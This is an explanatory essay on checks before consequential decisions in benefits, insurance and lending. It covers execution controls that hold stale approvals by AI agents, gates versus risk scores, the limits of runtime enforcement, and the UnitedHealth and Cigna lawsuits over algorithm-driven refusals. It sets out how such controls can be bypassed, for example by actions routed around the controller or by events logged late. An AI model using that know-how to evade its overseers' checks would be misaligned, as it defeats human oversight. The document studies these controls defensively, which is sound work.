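Economists make a related argument about irreversible investments. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop a wild area when the value of preserving it is still uncertain. If it is developed now, anything learned later can't change the decision. Waiting keeps both options open, which has value even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

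The OECD defines quasi-option value, a term from economics, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn something before making it.

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 60% chance that a tenant no longer qualifies for her $900 monthly benefit. A payslip arriving in a month will settle the question. If the agency stops paying now and she was eligible, she loses her flat, a permanent loss worth $5,000 to her. Stopping now has an expected cost of 0.4 × $5,000 = $2,000. Waiting costs at most 0.6 × $900 = $540 in benefits she was not owed. The agency should wait, even though she is probably ineligible. If no payslip were coming, the agency would spend the $540 and face the same choice a month later.

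Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the decision-maker did. The payslip does arrive whatever the lender decides, but information about repayment does not. A lender that postpones a decision may discover a mistake in the credit file, but it can't find out by waiting whether the applicant would have repaid.

The same reasoning applies to Child Benefit. HMRC took its pilot, in which 61% of investigated families were ineligible, as support for suspending payments immediately. At 2026–27 rates, a family with the average number of children receives about £170 a month, so HMRC can lose at most that much by paying an ineligible family for another month. With 61% ineligible and 39% eligible, immediate suspension is the better choice only if the lasting harm to an eligible family averages less than about £270 (170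 × 61/39). In the full rollout, with 38% ineligible and 59% eligible, the limit falls to about £110.

HMRC estimated that the rollout would save £60 million by ending about 9,500 ineligible claims, or £6,300 per claim. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father whose payments stopped because HMRC had no record of his return from a five-day holiday in Vienna. Asking claimants first, and paying them for another month while waiting for a reply, would have reduced the estimated saving by less than 3%.

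### A model of what a check is worth

A simple formula combines these considerations. It is an illustration, and its figures do not come from a real programme. The value of a prior check on one decision is

*p* × *s* × *H* × (1 − *a* × *r*) − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *s* is the chance that the check catches the error, and *H* is the harm the error would do if nobody corrected it. Without a prior check, *a* is the chance that someone discovers the error later and *r* is the share of the harm that the operator then undoes. The cost of the check is *c*.

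Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong, the check catches 60% of errors and each uncorrected error does $10,000 of harm. The check prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $300 of harm per decision. The formula subtracts the part of that harm that would have been undone later without the check.

| Later discovery (*a*) | Harm then undone (*r*) | Value of the check before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | $270 |
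| 20% | 95% | $243 |
| 90% | 50% | $165 |
| 90% | 95% | About $44 |

A check that costs $100 is worth making in every row except the last. Better compensation alone makes little difference. If people discover only a fifth of the errors, raising *r* from 50% to 95% lowers the value of the check by just $27. An operator can justify relying on later correction only if it finds most of its errors and repairs most of the harm.

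Whether the check is worth its cost also depends on the error rate. At a cost of $100, the check breaks even when about 1.9% of decisions are wrong in the first row and 11.5% in the last. An operator that does not know its error rate cannot tell whether the check is worthwhile, which is a practical reason to re-decide a random sample of decisions.

The three factors in *Mathews* correspond to *H*, to *p* and *s* together, and to *c*. Powell and Brennan disagreed largely about *r*. Powell assumed back pay would make up for almost everything, but Brennan had evidence that it would not.

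The formula is easy to misapply. *H* has to be the harm to the affected person, since a wrong refusal may cost the operator nothing. And *a* has to be the chance that people would later discover the errors the check would catch, which may be more obvious than other errors. If people would eventually have spotted 60% of those errors instead of 20%, the value in the first row falls from $270 to $210.

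### When waiting does the harm

Justice Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, predicted that the ruling would hurt the people it was meant to help. He reasoned that a government that could not easily stop paying someone would investigate exhaustively before it started, leaving new claimants destitute while they waited. He also expected the Court to later require full judicial review before any cut. The Court instead required less in *Mathews*, but the worry about new claimants does not depend on that prediction, because an agency that finds it expensive to end payments has a reason to be slower in granting them.

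The model can include this harm as part of *c*. If staff time costs $60 and each day's delay costs an applicant $15, a check worth $270 before these costs does more good than harm only if it takes less than 14 days.

Checks for wrong payments also delay payments to honest people. Suppose an insurer holds 100 payments of $5,000 for ten days each to check for fraud. Two are fraudulent, and the insurer catches 60% of fraud. The hold saves $6,000 on average, but the 98 honest policyholders wait a total of 980 days. If a day's wait costs each of them more than about $6, the hold does more harm than it prevents. The insurer would do better to hold only the payments it has a specific reason to doubt. Even those holds should have a time limit when the policyholder needs the money for something like a roof repair.

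Continuing benefits during an appeal can lead to overpayments, and the Court conceded in *Goldberg* that the state would probably never recover the money. It suggested holding hearings promptly. If 100 people keep $900 a month while they appeal and 70 of them lose, a three-month process costs the agency $189,000 in benefits those 70 were not entitled to, and a twelve-month process costs $756,000. Most of the larger sum comes from the agency's delay. Faster hearings would also leave unsuccessful claimants with smaller debts.

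### Cuts and first payments

Holding a decision preserves the existing situation, so whom it protects depends on what that situation is.

| Decision under review | What happens during the hold | Who bears the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a disability payment | The person is still paid | The agency, if she was ineligible |
| Ending cover partway through a nursing stay | The insurer still pays | The insurer, if cover should have ended |
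| A first claim for disability benefit | The applicant gets nothing | The applicant |
| A request for nursing-facility care | The patient is not admitted, unless she can pay | The patient |

The rules on continued benefits reflect this divide. The Social Security Administration stated in an archived version of its regulations that these rules do not apply to an initial decision on an application. A person who already receives the benefit can keep it during an appeal, but an equally disabled and equally poor person who has just applied has no benefit to continue.

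Treating current recipients and applicants differently has some justification. Someone who already receives a benefit has passed one eligibility check and may have signed a lease relying on that income. But an applicant can have even less to live on, and while her application is held for review, she is no better off than if it had been refused.

An operator can protect applicants better by checking refusals before they take effect and letting approvals through. An agency that makes 2,000 decisions a day and refuses 400 could pay the other 1,600 applicants immediately and have staff check only the refusals before they go out. Only the applicants the agency was about to refuse would wait. Some of them would be paid instead, and the rest would learn a little later that they must appeal or look elsewhere. These checks would not catch wrong approvals, which the agency would have to look for separately.

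If every application has to be checked, the agency could make provisional payments whenever a check misses its deadline, which would shift the cost of delay from applicants to the agency. At $900 a month, with 20% of applicants eventually found ineligible and nothing recovered from them, two months of provisional payments would cost the agency an average of $360 per applicant in payments to ineligible people. The eligible 80% would have an income while they waited. Lenders have no close equivalent, because an applicant who receives a provisional loan still has to repay it.

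## How a control at the point of execution works

An operator can complete a check days before a decision takes effect, and the facts may change in the meantime. An execution control is a check that can still hold, change or stop a decision at the point of execution, such as when an insurer sends a payment or an agency ends a benefit. It consists of one or more gates, each of which is a mandatory condition, such as "a senior reviewer has approved this amount". The action may proceed only if every gate passes.

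One of the main uses of a control at the point of execution is to catch stale approvals. An approval is stale if it was valid when given but no longer fits the facts, the rules or the approver's authority when the operator acts on it. The $4,800 approval for the flooded kitchen, given under a $5,000 limit, became stale when the $7,200 estimate arrived.

Other safeguards would do less about that claim:

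| Safeguard | When it operates | What it could do about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Before the system goes live | Show that the system usually applies the $5,000 limit |
| Access permission | When the agent calls the payment system | Confirm that this agent may make payments |
| Monitoring | While the system runs | Show that average payouts are rising |
| Audit | After the payment | Find that no senior reviewer approved it |
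| Execution control | Immediately before the payment | Hold the payment |

Access permission is the easiest of these to mistake for an execution control, because both can block a payment. But an agent can still have permission to make payments after its approval of a particular claim becomes outdated. The method in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) tracks the agent's authority and the basis of its approvals separately, since either can change without the other.

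*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) ranks checking an action before it happens above reviewing the logs afterwards, which it treats as a fallback for when software cannot intercept the action. An operator can do both, because a control that checks every action also leaves a record for auditors.

### A mortgage rule against stale approvals

Mortgage lenders have used a similar control for years. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, runs Desktop Underwriter (DU), a program that assesses applications. Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019) requires the loan terms at closing to match the lender's last submission to DU or fall within set tolerances. Otherwise, the lender must resubmit the application. Fannie Mae's *Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) applies the same principle to new debt or lower income discovered between the underwriting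 decision and the closing.

The tolerances save lenders from repeating a decision over a trivial change. In Fannie Mae's 2019 examples, a lender must resubmit if the borrower's debts turn out to take 40% of her income instead of 35%. It must also resubmit after a rise from 44% to 46%, but not after one from 46% to 48%. Because the same two-point rise can matter at one level and not at another, whoever sets a tolerance needs to know where the underlying rule changes.

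The rule applies only to loans that are about to close, so it does not help an applicant who pays off a debt the day after the lender rejects her.

### From approval to payment

Bhadane and colleagues set out a control of this kind for AI agents in October 2026. They distinguish an approval, which is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, from an allowance, which is permission to carry out the action now. A program called the controller issues allowances by following fixed rules, without using a language model, so the same records always produce the same answer.

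The $4,800 claim would pass through it as follows:

1. The agent approves the claim and proposes the payment.
2. The controller reconstructs the current state of the claim from a log to which the insurer can add events but from which it cannot remove them.
3. It checks the amount, the agent's authority, the required evidence, the version of the policy that applies and whether the insurer could undo the payment.
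4. Everything passes, so it issues an allowance. It also records every input it used, with its value and version. This record, the "decision read set", includes the $4,800 estimate and the $5,000 limit.
5. The $7,200 estimate arrives and enters the log. Because the amount is in the read set, the controller marks the decision as stale and checks the claim again.
6. The new amount needs a senior reviewer, so the insurer's system holds the payment and refers the claim.
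7. The reviewer approves $7,200. The controller repeats all its checks and issues a new allowance.
8. Immediately before sending the money, the payment program asks the controller whether the allowance is still current.

Changing the policyholder's phone number would not affect the allowance, because the number is not in the read set. If the contractor withdrew the new estimate and the amount went back to $4,800, the old allowance would stay invalid and the controller would have to decide again.

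Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the amount with the limit before payment would also catch the $7,200. The recorded basis is more useful when no figure crosses a limit. In their commercial property example, a senior underwriter reviews three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines and properly approves the policy, and an inspector then reports a fourth. The underwriter still has the authority and the approval is still on file, so only a record of what the underwriter reviewed shows that the approval does not cover the fourth exception.

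The same method could stop a stale refusal, although the examples given for it concern payments and new policies. Suppose an insurer decides on Monday to refuse a treatment because a test result is missing. The result arrives on Tuesday, and the refusal letter is due to go out on Wednesday. The control would hold the letter only if the insurer had listed issuing a refusal among the actions that need an allowance.

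The controller can respond in seven ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Allow | The estimate is still $4,800, so the insurer pays |
| Monitor | A small doubt remains, but the insurer can recover the money, so it pays and watches the case |
| Require evidence | The contractor's report is missing |
| Escalate | The claim is now $7,200 and needs a senior reviewer |
| Pause | It is unclear which version of the policy applies |
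| Deny | The rules forbid anyone to make this payment |
| Roll back | The insurer has already paid and has to recover the money |

Bhadane and colleagues treat rollback separately from the other six responses because it remedies something that has already happened. If a proposed action has several problems, the controller applies the strictest response. The controller is also stricter with actions that nobody can undo, which is another reason for the reversibility label to reflect the affected person's losses as well as the operator's.

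The need for such a control depends partly on how long approved claims wait for payment. If 1% of approved claims change in some relevant way each day, about 10% will have changed after ten days (1 − 0.99¹⁰), compared with 1% after one day. An insurer that pays sooner will have fewer outdated approvals, even without the control.

### Checking and paying in one step

Even a check made immediately before payment can come too early, because a new estimate might arrive in the fraction of a second between the check and the payment.

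*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) uses AI agents that share a file to demonstrate how an approval can become outdated before it is used. One session reads the file and asks for approval to change it. While the request waits, another session gets its own approval and saves a newer version. Nobody has revoked the first session's approval, so acting on it can overwrite the newer version. Comparing version numbers before saving helps, but another session can still save a change between the comparison and the save. To prevent this, the software has to compare and save in a single operation that nothing can interrupt.

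An insurer can arrange this within its own database but usually cannot extend it to its bank. If the bank pays the claim but its confirmation gets lost, the insurer's system may try again and pay twice. Bhadane and colleagues give each payment a reference number that helps identify repeats, but they do not guarantee that the bank pays exactly once.

*HGC* (2026), a design for organisations that switch between AI agent providers, checks the authority and the approval again immediately before sending a request, and allows each approved request to be sent at most once. This limit prevents repeats, but if the request gets lost on the way, the payment may never arrive. Paying twice may be the worse mistake for an insurer, but a missing payment is usually worse for someone waiting for a benefit, so a benefits agency would also need to follow up payments that the bank has not confirmed.

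### The 42-case replay

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 scripted case histories, 27 with a fault and 15 without. They ran each case through two versions of the control, one that evaluated each proposed action only once and one that rechecked it after relevant changes. The cases included 43 proposed actions, 23 of which should not have gone ahead given how the facts turned out.

| Result | Without rechecking | With rechecking |
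|---|---|---|
| Harmful effects, out of 23 actions | 15 (65%) | 1 (4%) |
| Referrals to a person, out of 43 actions | 5 (12%) | 14 (33%) |
| Sound cases held unnecessarily, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |

Rechecking prevented all but one of the harmful effects. The exception came from a change that arrived after the controller had released the action but before the action took effect externally. Rechecking also held one sound case unnecessarily, because the amount had changed but stayed within the same limit. Fannie Mae's tolerances exist to avoid repeating checks for this kind of change.

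This was a weak test. The authors wrote both the rules and the cases, and they deliberately chose a comparison version that could not recheck anything. Two of the four authors work for a company in this business. In eight of the 23 actions, the fault was present from the start, and both versions caught it. In the other 15, something changed after the approval, and the version without rechecking missed every one. The 65% therefore depends on how many such cases the authors wrote. With five such cases instead of 15, it would have been 5 out of 13, or 38%.

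The replay shows that the rules work as intended and that rechecking sends more cases to people, but not how often approvals become outdated at a real insurer or whether its reviewers could handle the extra referrals. The paper also does not test its design against a simpler system that rereads the current rules before each payment.

*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. It tested teams of AI agents whose permissions changed while they worked, with 240 evaluations of each method. Agents that relied on a saved copy of the policy violated the current policy in 50% of evaluations. Rereading the policy allowed every authorised action and let through one wrong action. Adding a version check blocked wrong actions but could also block authorised ones. Most of the improvement came from rereading the policy. These results do not show that rereading would be enough when the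 policy stays the same but the facts of the case change, as with the fourth exception.

When the system in that experiment rejected outdated proposals and asked for new ones, none of the new proposals met all the requirements. A control that stops an incorrect payment therefore helps a policyholder only if someone then makes the correct one.

Bhadane and colleagues also tested whether recording the relevant inputs (the read set) reduces unnecessary work. In five extra cases, they added 10 to 20 irrelevant events after an approval. A version that treated every change as relevant reconsidered its decisions 74 times, while the version that used the read set never did. But the researchers had specified which facts mattered, and if a real operator leaves a relevant fact out of the read set, a stale approval can remain in force.

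### The four assumptions

Bhadane and colleagues prove that the controlled system never releases an irreversible or externally binding action without a current record that permits it. The proof depends on four assumptions:

1. Every consequential action goes through the controller. An employee who can change the payment database directly can get around it.
2. Every relevant event reaches the log before any action that depends on it. If the $7,200 estimate is still in an adjuster's inbox, the controller will allow the $4,800 payment.
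3. Nobody alters the log, the past decisions or the stored versions of the rules.
4. The final check and the release of the action form one step, with no new event in between.

The proof is short, and the guarantee holds only if these assumptions do. The first is hard to confirm in a large organisation with old systems. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, notes that a rule about sending messages works only if its designer has identified every way of sending them, including those deep in the system. For AI agents that can run their own code, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* assumes, without proving it, that the system is built to intercept every action.

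I expect the second assumption to fail most often in claims and benefits, because evidence arrives by post, by phone and from other organisations' computers. When it fails, the controller's records still look correct.

Even if all four hold, the guarantee covers only whether the approval is current. It does not cover whether $7,200 is the right estimate.

### Gates and scores

Some systems combine warning signs into a risk score and stop an action only if the score reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that this is unsafe for mandatory conditions and proposes a "runtime assurance contract", in which every mandatory gate must pass.

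Suppose an insurer assigns a weight of 0.45 to a missing senior approval, 0.30 to missing evidence and 0.25 to an outdated estimate. It stops a payment if the weights of the problems present add up to at least 0.6. Zabolotnii tested these weights and this threshold, but the insurer is invented.

| Problems present | Score | With the score | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Pays | Pays |
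| Outdated estimate | 0.25 | Pays | Stops |
| Missing evidence | 0.30 | Pays | Stops |
| Missing approval | 0.45 | Pays | Stops |
| Missing evidence and outdated estimate | 0.55 | Pays | Stops |
| Missing approval and outdated estimate | 0.70 | Stops | Stops |
| Missing approval and missing evidence | 0.75 | Stops | Stops |
| All three | 1.00 | Stops | Stops |

The insurer made senior approval mandatory, but a payment without it scores only 0.45 and still goes out, because complete evidence and a current estimate keep the total below the threshold.

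Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would fix this. Zabolotnii proves a general version of the result. If each warning sign is either present or absent, all the weights are positive, and the score and the gates read the same signs, the two methods agree on every case exactly when the threshold is above zero and no higher than the smallest weight. The proof also assumes that each sign appears alone in at least one case. It has three parts:

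- If no warning sign is present, the score is zero, which is below the threshold. Both methods allow the action.
- If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any one sign is enough to reach it. The score then stops every action that the gates stop.
- If the threshold is higher than one of the weights, consider the case in which only that sign is present. Its score falls short of the threshold, so the action goes ahead, but the gates would stop it.

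A score can therefore replace gates only if its threshold is so low that nothing can offset a failure. With such a threshold, the weights no longer affect the decision. The proof does not cover signs expressed as probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a document is false.

Gates also help the affected person because the operator can tell her which condition failed, whereas a total score of 0.70 does not show the reason for the decision.

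Scores are still useful where one factor can legitimately offset another. For example, a lender may reasonably let a long record of repayment make up for a modest income. An operator can also use a score to choose which cases to review first, as long as a good score never overrides a failed gate.

Zabolotnii tested the two methods on coding agents, not on credit, claims or benefits cases. The main test used 174 constructed cases, half of them with a fault. With the weights and threshold in the table, the score let through 80 of the 87 faults. The gates let through seven at first and none after Zabolotnii improved the checks behind them, though the improvements came from studying the same cases. The best-tuned score then matched the gates on every case, and both methods wrongly stopped the same two sound actions.

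A fairer test used 124 cases that an AI model from another company had written without seeing the gates. The gates admitted 35 of the 79 faults. Zabolotnii then reviewed the failures. Seventeen were outside what the checks were supposed to detect, and two had passed only because of a flaw in the test setup. That left 16 missed faults out of the 62 that the gates should have stopped, or 26%. With so few cases, the uncertainty range is 17% to 38%.

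The tuned score admitted the same 35 faults because it relied on the same checks. Replacing a score with gates will stop problems from offsetting one another, but it will not catch a problem that none of the checks can detect. The figures would differ for insurance or benefits, where the faults and checks are different.

Zabolotnii also wrote 18 short sequences in which facts, rules or reviewers changed between an approval and an action. The full contract gave the intended answer in all 18. Gates that checked only the current state and kept no record of what earlier approvals had covered got 12 right. In a separate set of 72 attempted actions, another system with the same memory did as well as the contract. This suggests the memory matters more than the particular design, though both sets of cases were artificial.

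### Which rules a gate can enforce

Gates cannot enforce every rule, however well the operator builds its software. Schneider showed that a monitor with the power to stop a system can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". There must be an identifiable moment when the rule would be broken, so that the monitor can step in before it.

"Never pay $5,000 or more without senior approval" meets this test. "Every eligible claimant eventually gets paid" does not, because however long a claimant has waited, the agency might still pay her tomorrow. With a 30-day deadline, there is an identifiable moment when the rule is broken, but a gate still cannot enforce the rule because it cannot keep the deadline from passing. The agency needs enough staff to meet the deadline and an alarm when a case comes close to it.

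Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this reasoning to AI agents and shows that no gate can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate lets a payment through, it cannot take the money back when no confirmation follows, and if it blocks the payment, it may block one that someone was about to confirm. An operator could require the confirmation before the payment, but that is a different rule and might delay payments.

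A rule can also depend on something that software judges imperfectly, such as whether a refusal letter explains its reasons clearly. Suppose 100 of an insurer's 1,000 letters are unclear. One setting of the software stops 70 of them along with 45 clear letters, and a stricter setting stops 95 along with 270 clear ones. Ray proves that once an operator has found the best possible trade-off for the information it has, combining that information differently cannot improve the trade-off. The operator would need new information, such as the results of a reading test with actual policyholders.

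*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers six criteria for deciding which rules to enforce while a system runs. The table applies them to two conditions that may arise when a US state ends someone's Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes.

| Criterion | "The state sent notice at least ten days before" | "The person is well enough to work" |
|---|---|---|
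| Is it too late to check afterwards? | Often | Often |
| Can software see the relevant facts beforehand? | Yes, from two dates | Only in part |
| Is the rule precise? | Yes | No |
| Can software apply it without human judgment? | Yes | No |
| Is a mistake hard to undo? | Often | Often |
| Does the check leave clear evidence? | Yes | It shows who decided, but not whether they were right |

The two conditions are equally urgent, but only the notice rule makes a good gate. An agency can still be tempted to automate an urgent rule that makes a poor gate, by replacing a condition like "well enough to work" with something easier to measure, such as "has not seen a doctor this month". Koch warns that translating a broad requirement into a technical one can narrow it misleadingly in this way.

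Koch assigns rules that fail the criteria to the system's design, to human review or to later audit. In Koch's example of an agent that buys supplies, a €5,000 approval limit becomes a gate, while fairness between suppliers depends on how the organisation designs and audits its rankings. The criteria are a practical guide based on earlier work, and Koch has not tested whether organisations that use them make better choices.

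### Ending someone's Medicaid

States must generally begin enforcing a work requirement of 80 hours a month for certain adults on Medicaid by January 2027, according to the *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that oversees the program. The law firm Mintz explains in *What do Medicaid community engagement requirements mean* (2026) that states must first try to renew a person's coverage using data they can already get. If they need more information, they must send a partly completed form and allow at least 30 days for a reply. Before ending coverage, they must also consider whether the person qualifies for Medicaid in some other way.

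The older federal rules in *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), also require the state, in most cases, to send a notice at least ten days before coverage ends. The notice must give specific reasons and explain the right to a hearing. If the person asks for a hearing before the end date, the state generally has to continue coverage until it decides the case.

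A state could turn these duties into gates:

| Gate | What software can check | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The state tried to renew coverage from available data | The log shows each search and its result | The state runs the missing searches |
| The person had time to reply | At least 30 days passed after the state sent the form | The state waits |
| The state considered other ways to qualify | The file has a result for each one | An official assesses the missing ones |
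| The notice was complete and on time | It contains every required part and went out at least ten days before | The state sends a new notice and moves the date |
| The person has not asked for a hearing | The appeals system shows no request | Coverage continues until the decision |
| The basis of the decision has not changed | Every recorded input has the same value as before | The state decides again |

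Suppose that in 2027 a state's data shows a woman working 60 hours in a month, 20 fewer than required. She does not return the form within 30 days, and she does not seem to qualify for coverage in any other way. The state decides to end her coverage on 31 May and sends the notice on 15 May. On 28 May her employer corrects its records to show that she worked 85 hours.

When the system tries to end her coverage on 31 May, the control detects that the hours have changed. Her coverage continues and the state decides again. This protects her even though she never replied to a letter. If the employer's correction waits in a queue until 3 June, the termination passes every gate and she loses her coverage. The control has worked as designed, but the design depends on relevant events reaching the log in time, and the state did not meet that condition.

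The agency also has to decide what happens when a gate returns no result, for example because the appeals system is down. Under Zabolotnii's rule, an unknown result blocks the action, just as a failure does. The agency therefore holds the money if the action is a payment, and should continue coverage if it is a termination. A programmer who has the system "stop on error" could instead cut people off whenever a database fails.

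Exceptions to the normal notice period need their own checks. The federal rules let a state shorten the notice to five days if it has facts indicating probable fraud, which it must verify through other sources if possible. A state can also send the notice as late as the day benefits end if it has facts confirming that the person has died. Software can check that a death record is on file and that the name and date of birth match. Wells Fargo mistakenly believed that about 190 of its borrowers had died, which suggests that the exception for deaths should have a stricter check than the ordinary route.

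These gates would not protect someone from an error that the gates cannot detect. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) report in *'I just wanted to give up'* that Michigan denied Medicaid to Marie Noon, who was eligible, in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system. The state reversed the decision only after months of pushback. Similar gates on new refusals could have caught the error if they had compared her file with an independent source.

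The fault described earlier, reading monthly wages as weekly ones, would pass every gate because the notice goes out on time and nothing in the record changes before the end date. The rule itself can also be wrong. Even if a control had confirmed that every Robodebt demand followed the averaging formula, the demands would still have been unlawful.

### A judgment that passes every gate

The new Medicaid rules excuse some people who are too ill to work. *A Cancer Survivor Hoped To Work* (Houghton, 2026) reports that states are struggling to decide who is sick enough.

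A control can confirm that the file contains a recent medical report, that the report came from the person's own doctor and that an official with the right authority signed the decision. It can also compare the decision with the recorded facts and stop it if, for example, the official wrote that the person had no diagnosis but the report lists one. Bhadane and colleagues describe these as checks of completeness, source and consistency. They state that their control cannot establish whether a judgment is correct, and it refers such questions to a person.

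Suppose two officials read in the same report that a woman recovering from cancer tires easily and can manage light activity on most days. One concludes that she can work 80 hours a month, and the other that she cannot. Each cites the report accurately, gives reasons and has the authority to decide. Both decisions would pass every gate, although one of them ends her coverage.

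## When human review counts as a control

An execution control can pass a case to a person when no rule settles it, such as whether a woman recovering from cancer can work 80 hours a month. This helps her only if the official can disagree with the software and change what happens. A signature on the decision is not enough to show that. Human review works as a control if it meets five conditions:

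- The reviewer sees the evidence in the case, not just a recommendation or a summary.
- The reviewer has the authority to change or stop the decision.
- The reviewer has enough time to read the evidence and, if necessary, to disagree.
- Disagreeing does not hurt the reviewer's pay, performance rating or job.
- The reviewer acts before the decision takes effect.

A review can be useless if it fails just one condition. HMRC's staff decided on each Child Benefit suspension before it took effect, but without the payroll check that would have cleared some of the families. The junior underwriter in the commercial property example had the authority to approve the policy but relied on an agent's misleading summary. A doctor who decides an appeal may meet the first four conditions, but by then the patient may already have gone home without care.

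The time reviewers have and the penalties they face are the hardest conditions to check from outside, because they depend on how the operator manages its staff. Both are central to two American lawsuits in which patients say software refused their claims and the insurers say doctors did.

### nH Predict and the 1% target

The lead case against UnitedHealth is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth replaced doctors' judgment with nH Predict, which compares a patient with a database of about six million others.

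The most serious allegation about how staff worked is that naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed this target risked discipline. Potter, a critic of health insurers, attributes this to internal documents reported by the health news outlet STAT. The court has made no finding on the target.

If the report is accurate, it matters a great deal whether the target applied to each stay or to a coordinator's average. For a single stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, which leaves almost no room for judgment. If the target applied to the average across 50 patients, each with a projected stay of 20 days, the coordinator could exceed the projected total of 1,000 days by ten. One patient who needed 30 days would use up the whole allowance, and the next who needed longer could stay only if someone else left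 early or the coordinator missed the target. The coordinator would still have the authority to approve a longer stay, but would also have a personal reason not to.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict software is used to refuse care, saying that only physicians refuse care and that they do not rely on the program when they do. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is necessary, a physician serving as medical director reviews the patient's clinical information. The company describes nH Predict as a planning tool that helps families and nursing facilities prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging care at home.

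The company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews of whether a stay should continue, although they make the final decision on timing using their clinical judgment. This could affect who gets refused even if no physician ever sees a prediction. If each review carried a 5% chance of a wrong refusal, a patient whose short predicted stay led to four reviews would have a 19% chance of being wrongly refused at some point (1 − 0.95⁴), compared with 5% for an identical patient who had one review.

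UnitedHealth's staff numbers allow a rough estimate of how much time a physician might have for each case. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work for naviHealth. If every coordinator referred one case a day, each director would receive about 16 and could spend half an hour on each in an eight-hour day. If every coordinator referred two, each director would have 15 minutes per case. The actual number of referrals is needed to judge whether the directors have enough time.

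In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. The main question now is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case could end without establishing how many refusals were medically wrong.

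It may still produce good evidence about the reviewers. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on several subjects:

- how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions
- the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth
- the work of its internal AI Review Board
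- the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care

She did not require the program's source code or data. She also left open, until a later stage, whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The staff records could show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it.

The case is still some way from trial. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. These dates may have changed. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September Elkins extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. At the same hearing, she let UnitedHealth amend its answer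 to the complaint. The company wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs had objected in their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the request came more than a year after the deadline.

### PxDx and the 1.2 seconds

The second lawsuit concerns PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which the health insurer Cigna uses to check whether a treatment fits the diagnosis on the claim. The plaintiffs, relying on an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each and never opening the patients' files.

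At that speed, 300,000 refusals would take 100 hours of doctors' time. At 15 minutes each, they would take 75,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 200 doctors full time for the two months.

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says that PxDx speeds up the approval of covered services and sends a claim to a medical director if the codes do not meet its coverage policy. The director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information, and can then approve the refusal. Cigna says the review is efficient because its policies already reflect the scientific literature, and that its doctors can reverse a refusal on appeal if they receive evidence that the service was necessary.

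This argument is partly reasonable. If a policy covers a test for five diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a doctor may need only seconds to confirm the mismatch. But the clinic may have entered the wrong code or left out a second diagnosis, and the doctor would have to open the patient's file to find out. The time a doctor needs therefore depends on whether they are checking that two codes match or deciding whether the patient needed the test.

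The plaintiffs in a case against Cigna say that under their plans a medical director decides whether care is medically necessary. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

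On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Drozd therefore ruled on what the plan's wording allows, and did not find that Cigna's doctors worked as alleged or spent 1.2 seconds on each request.

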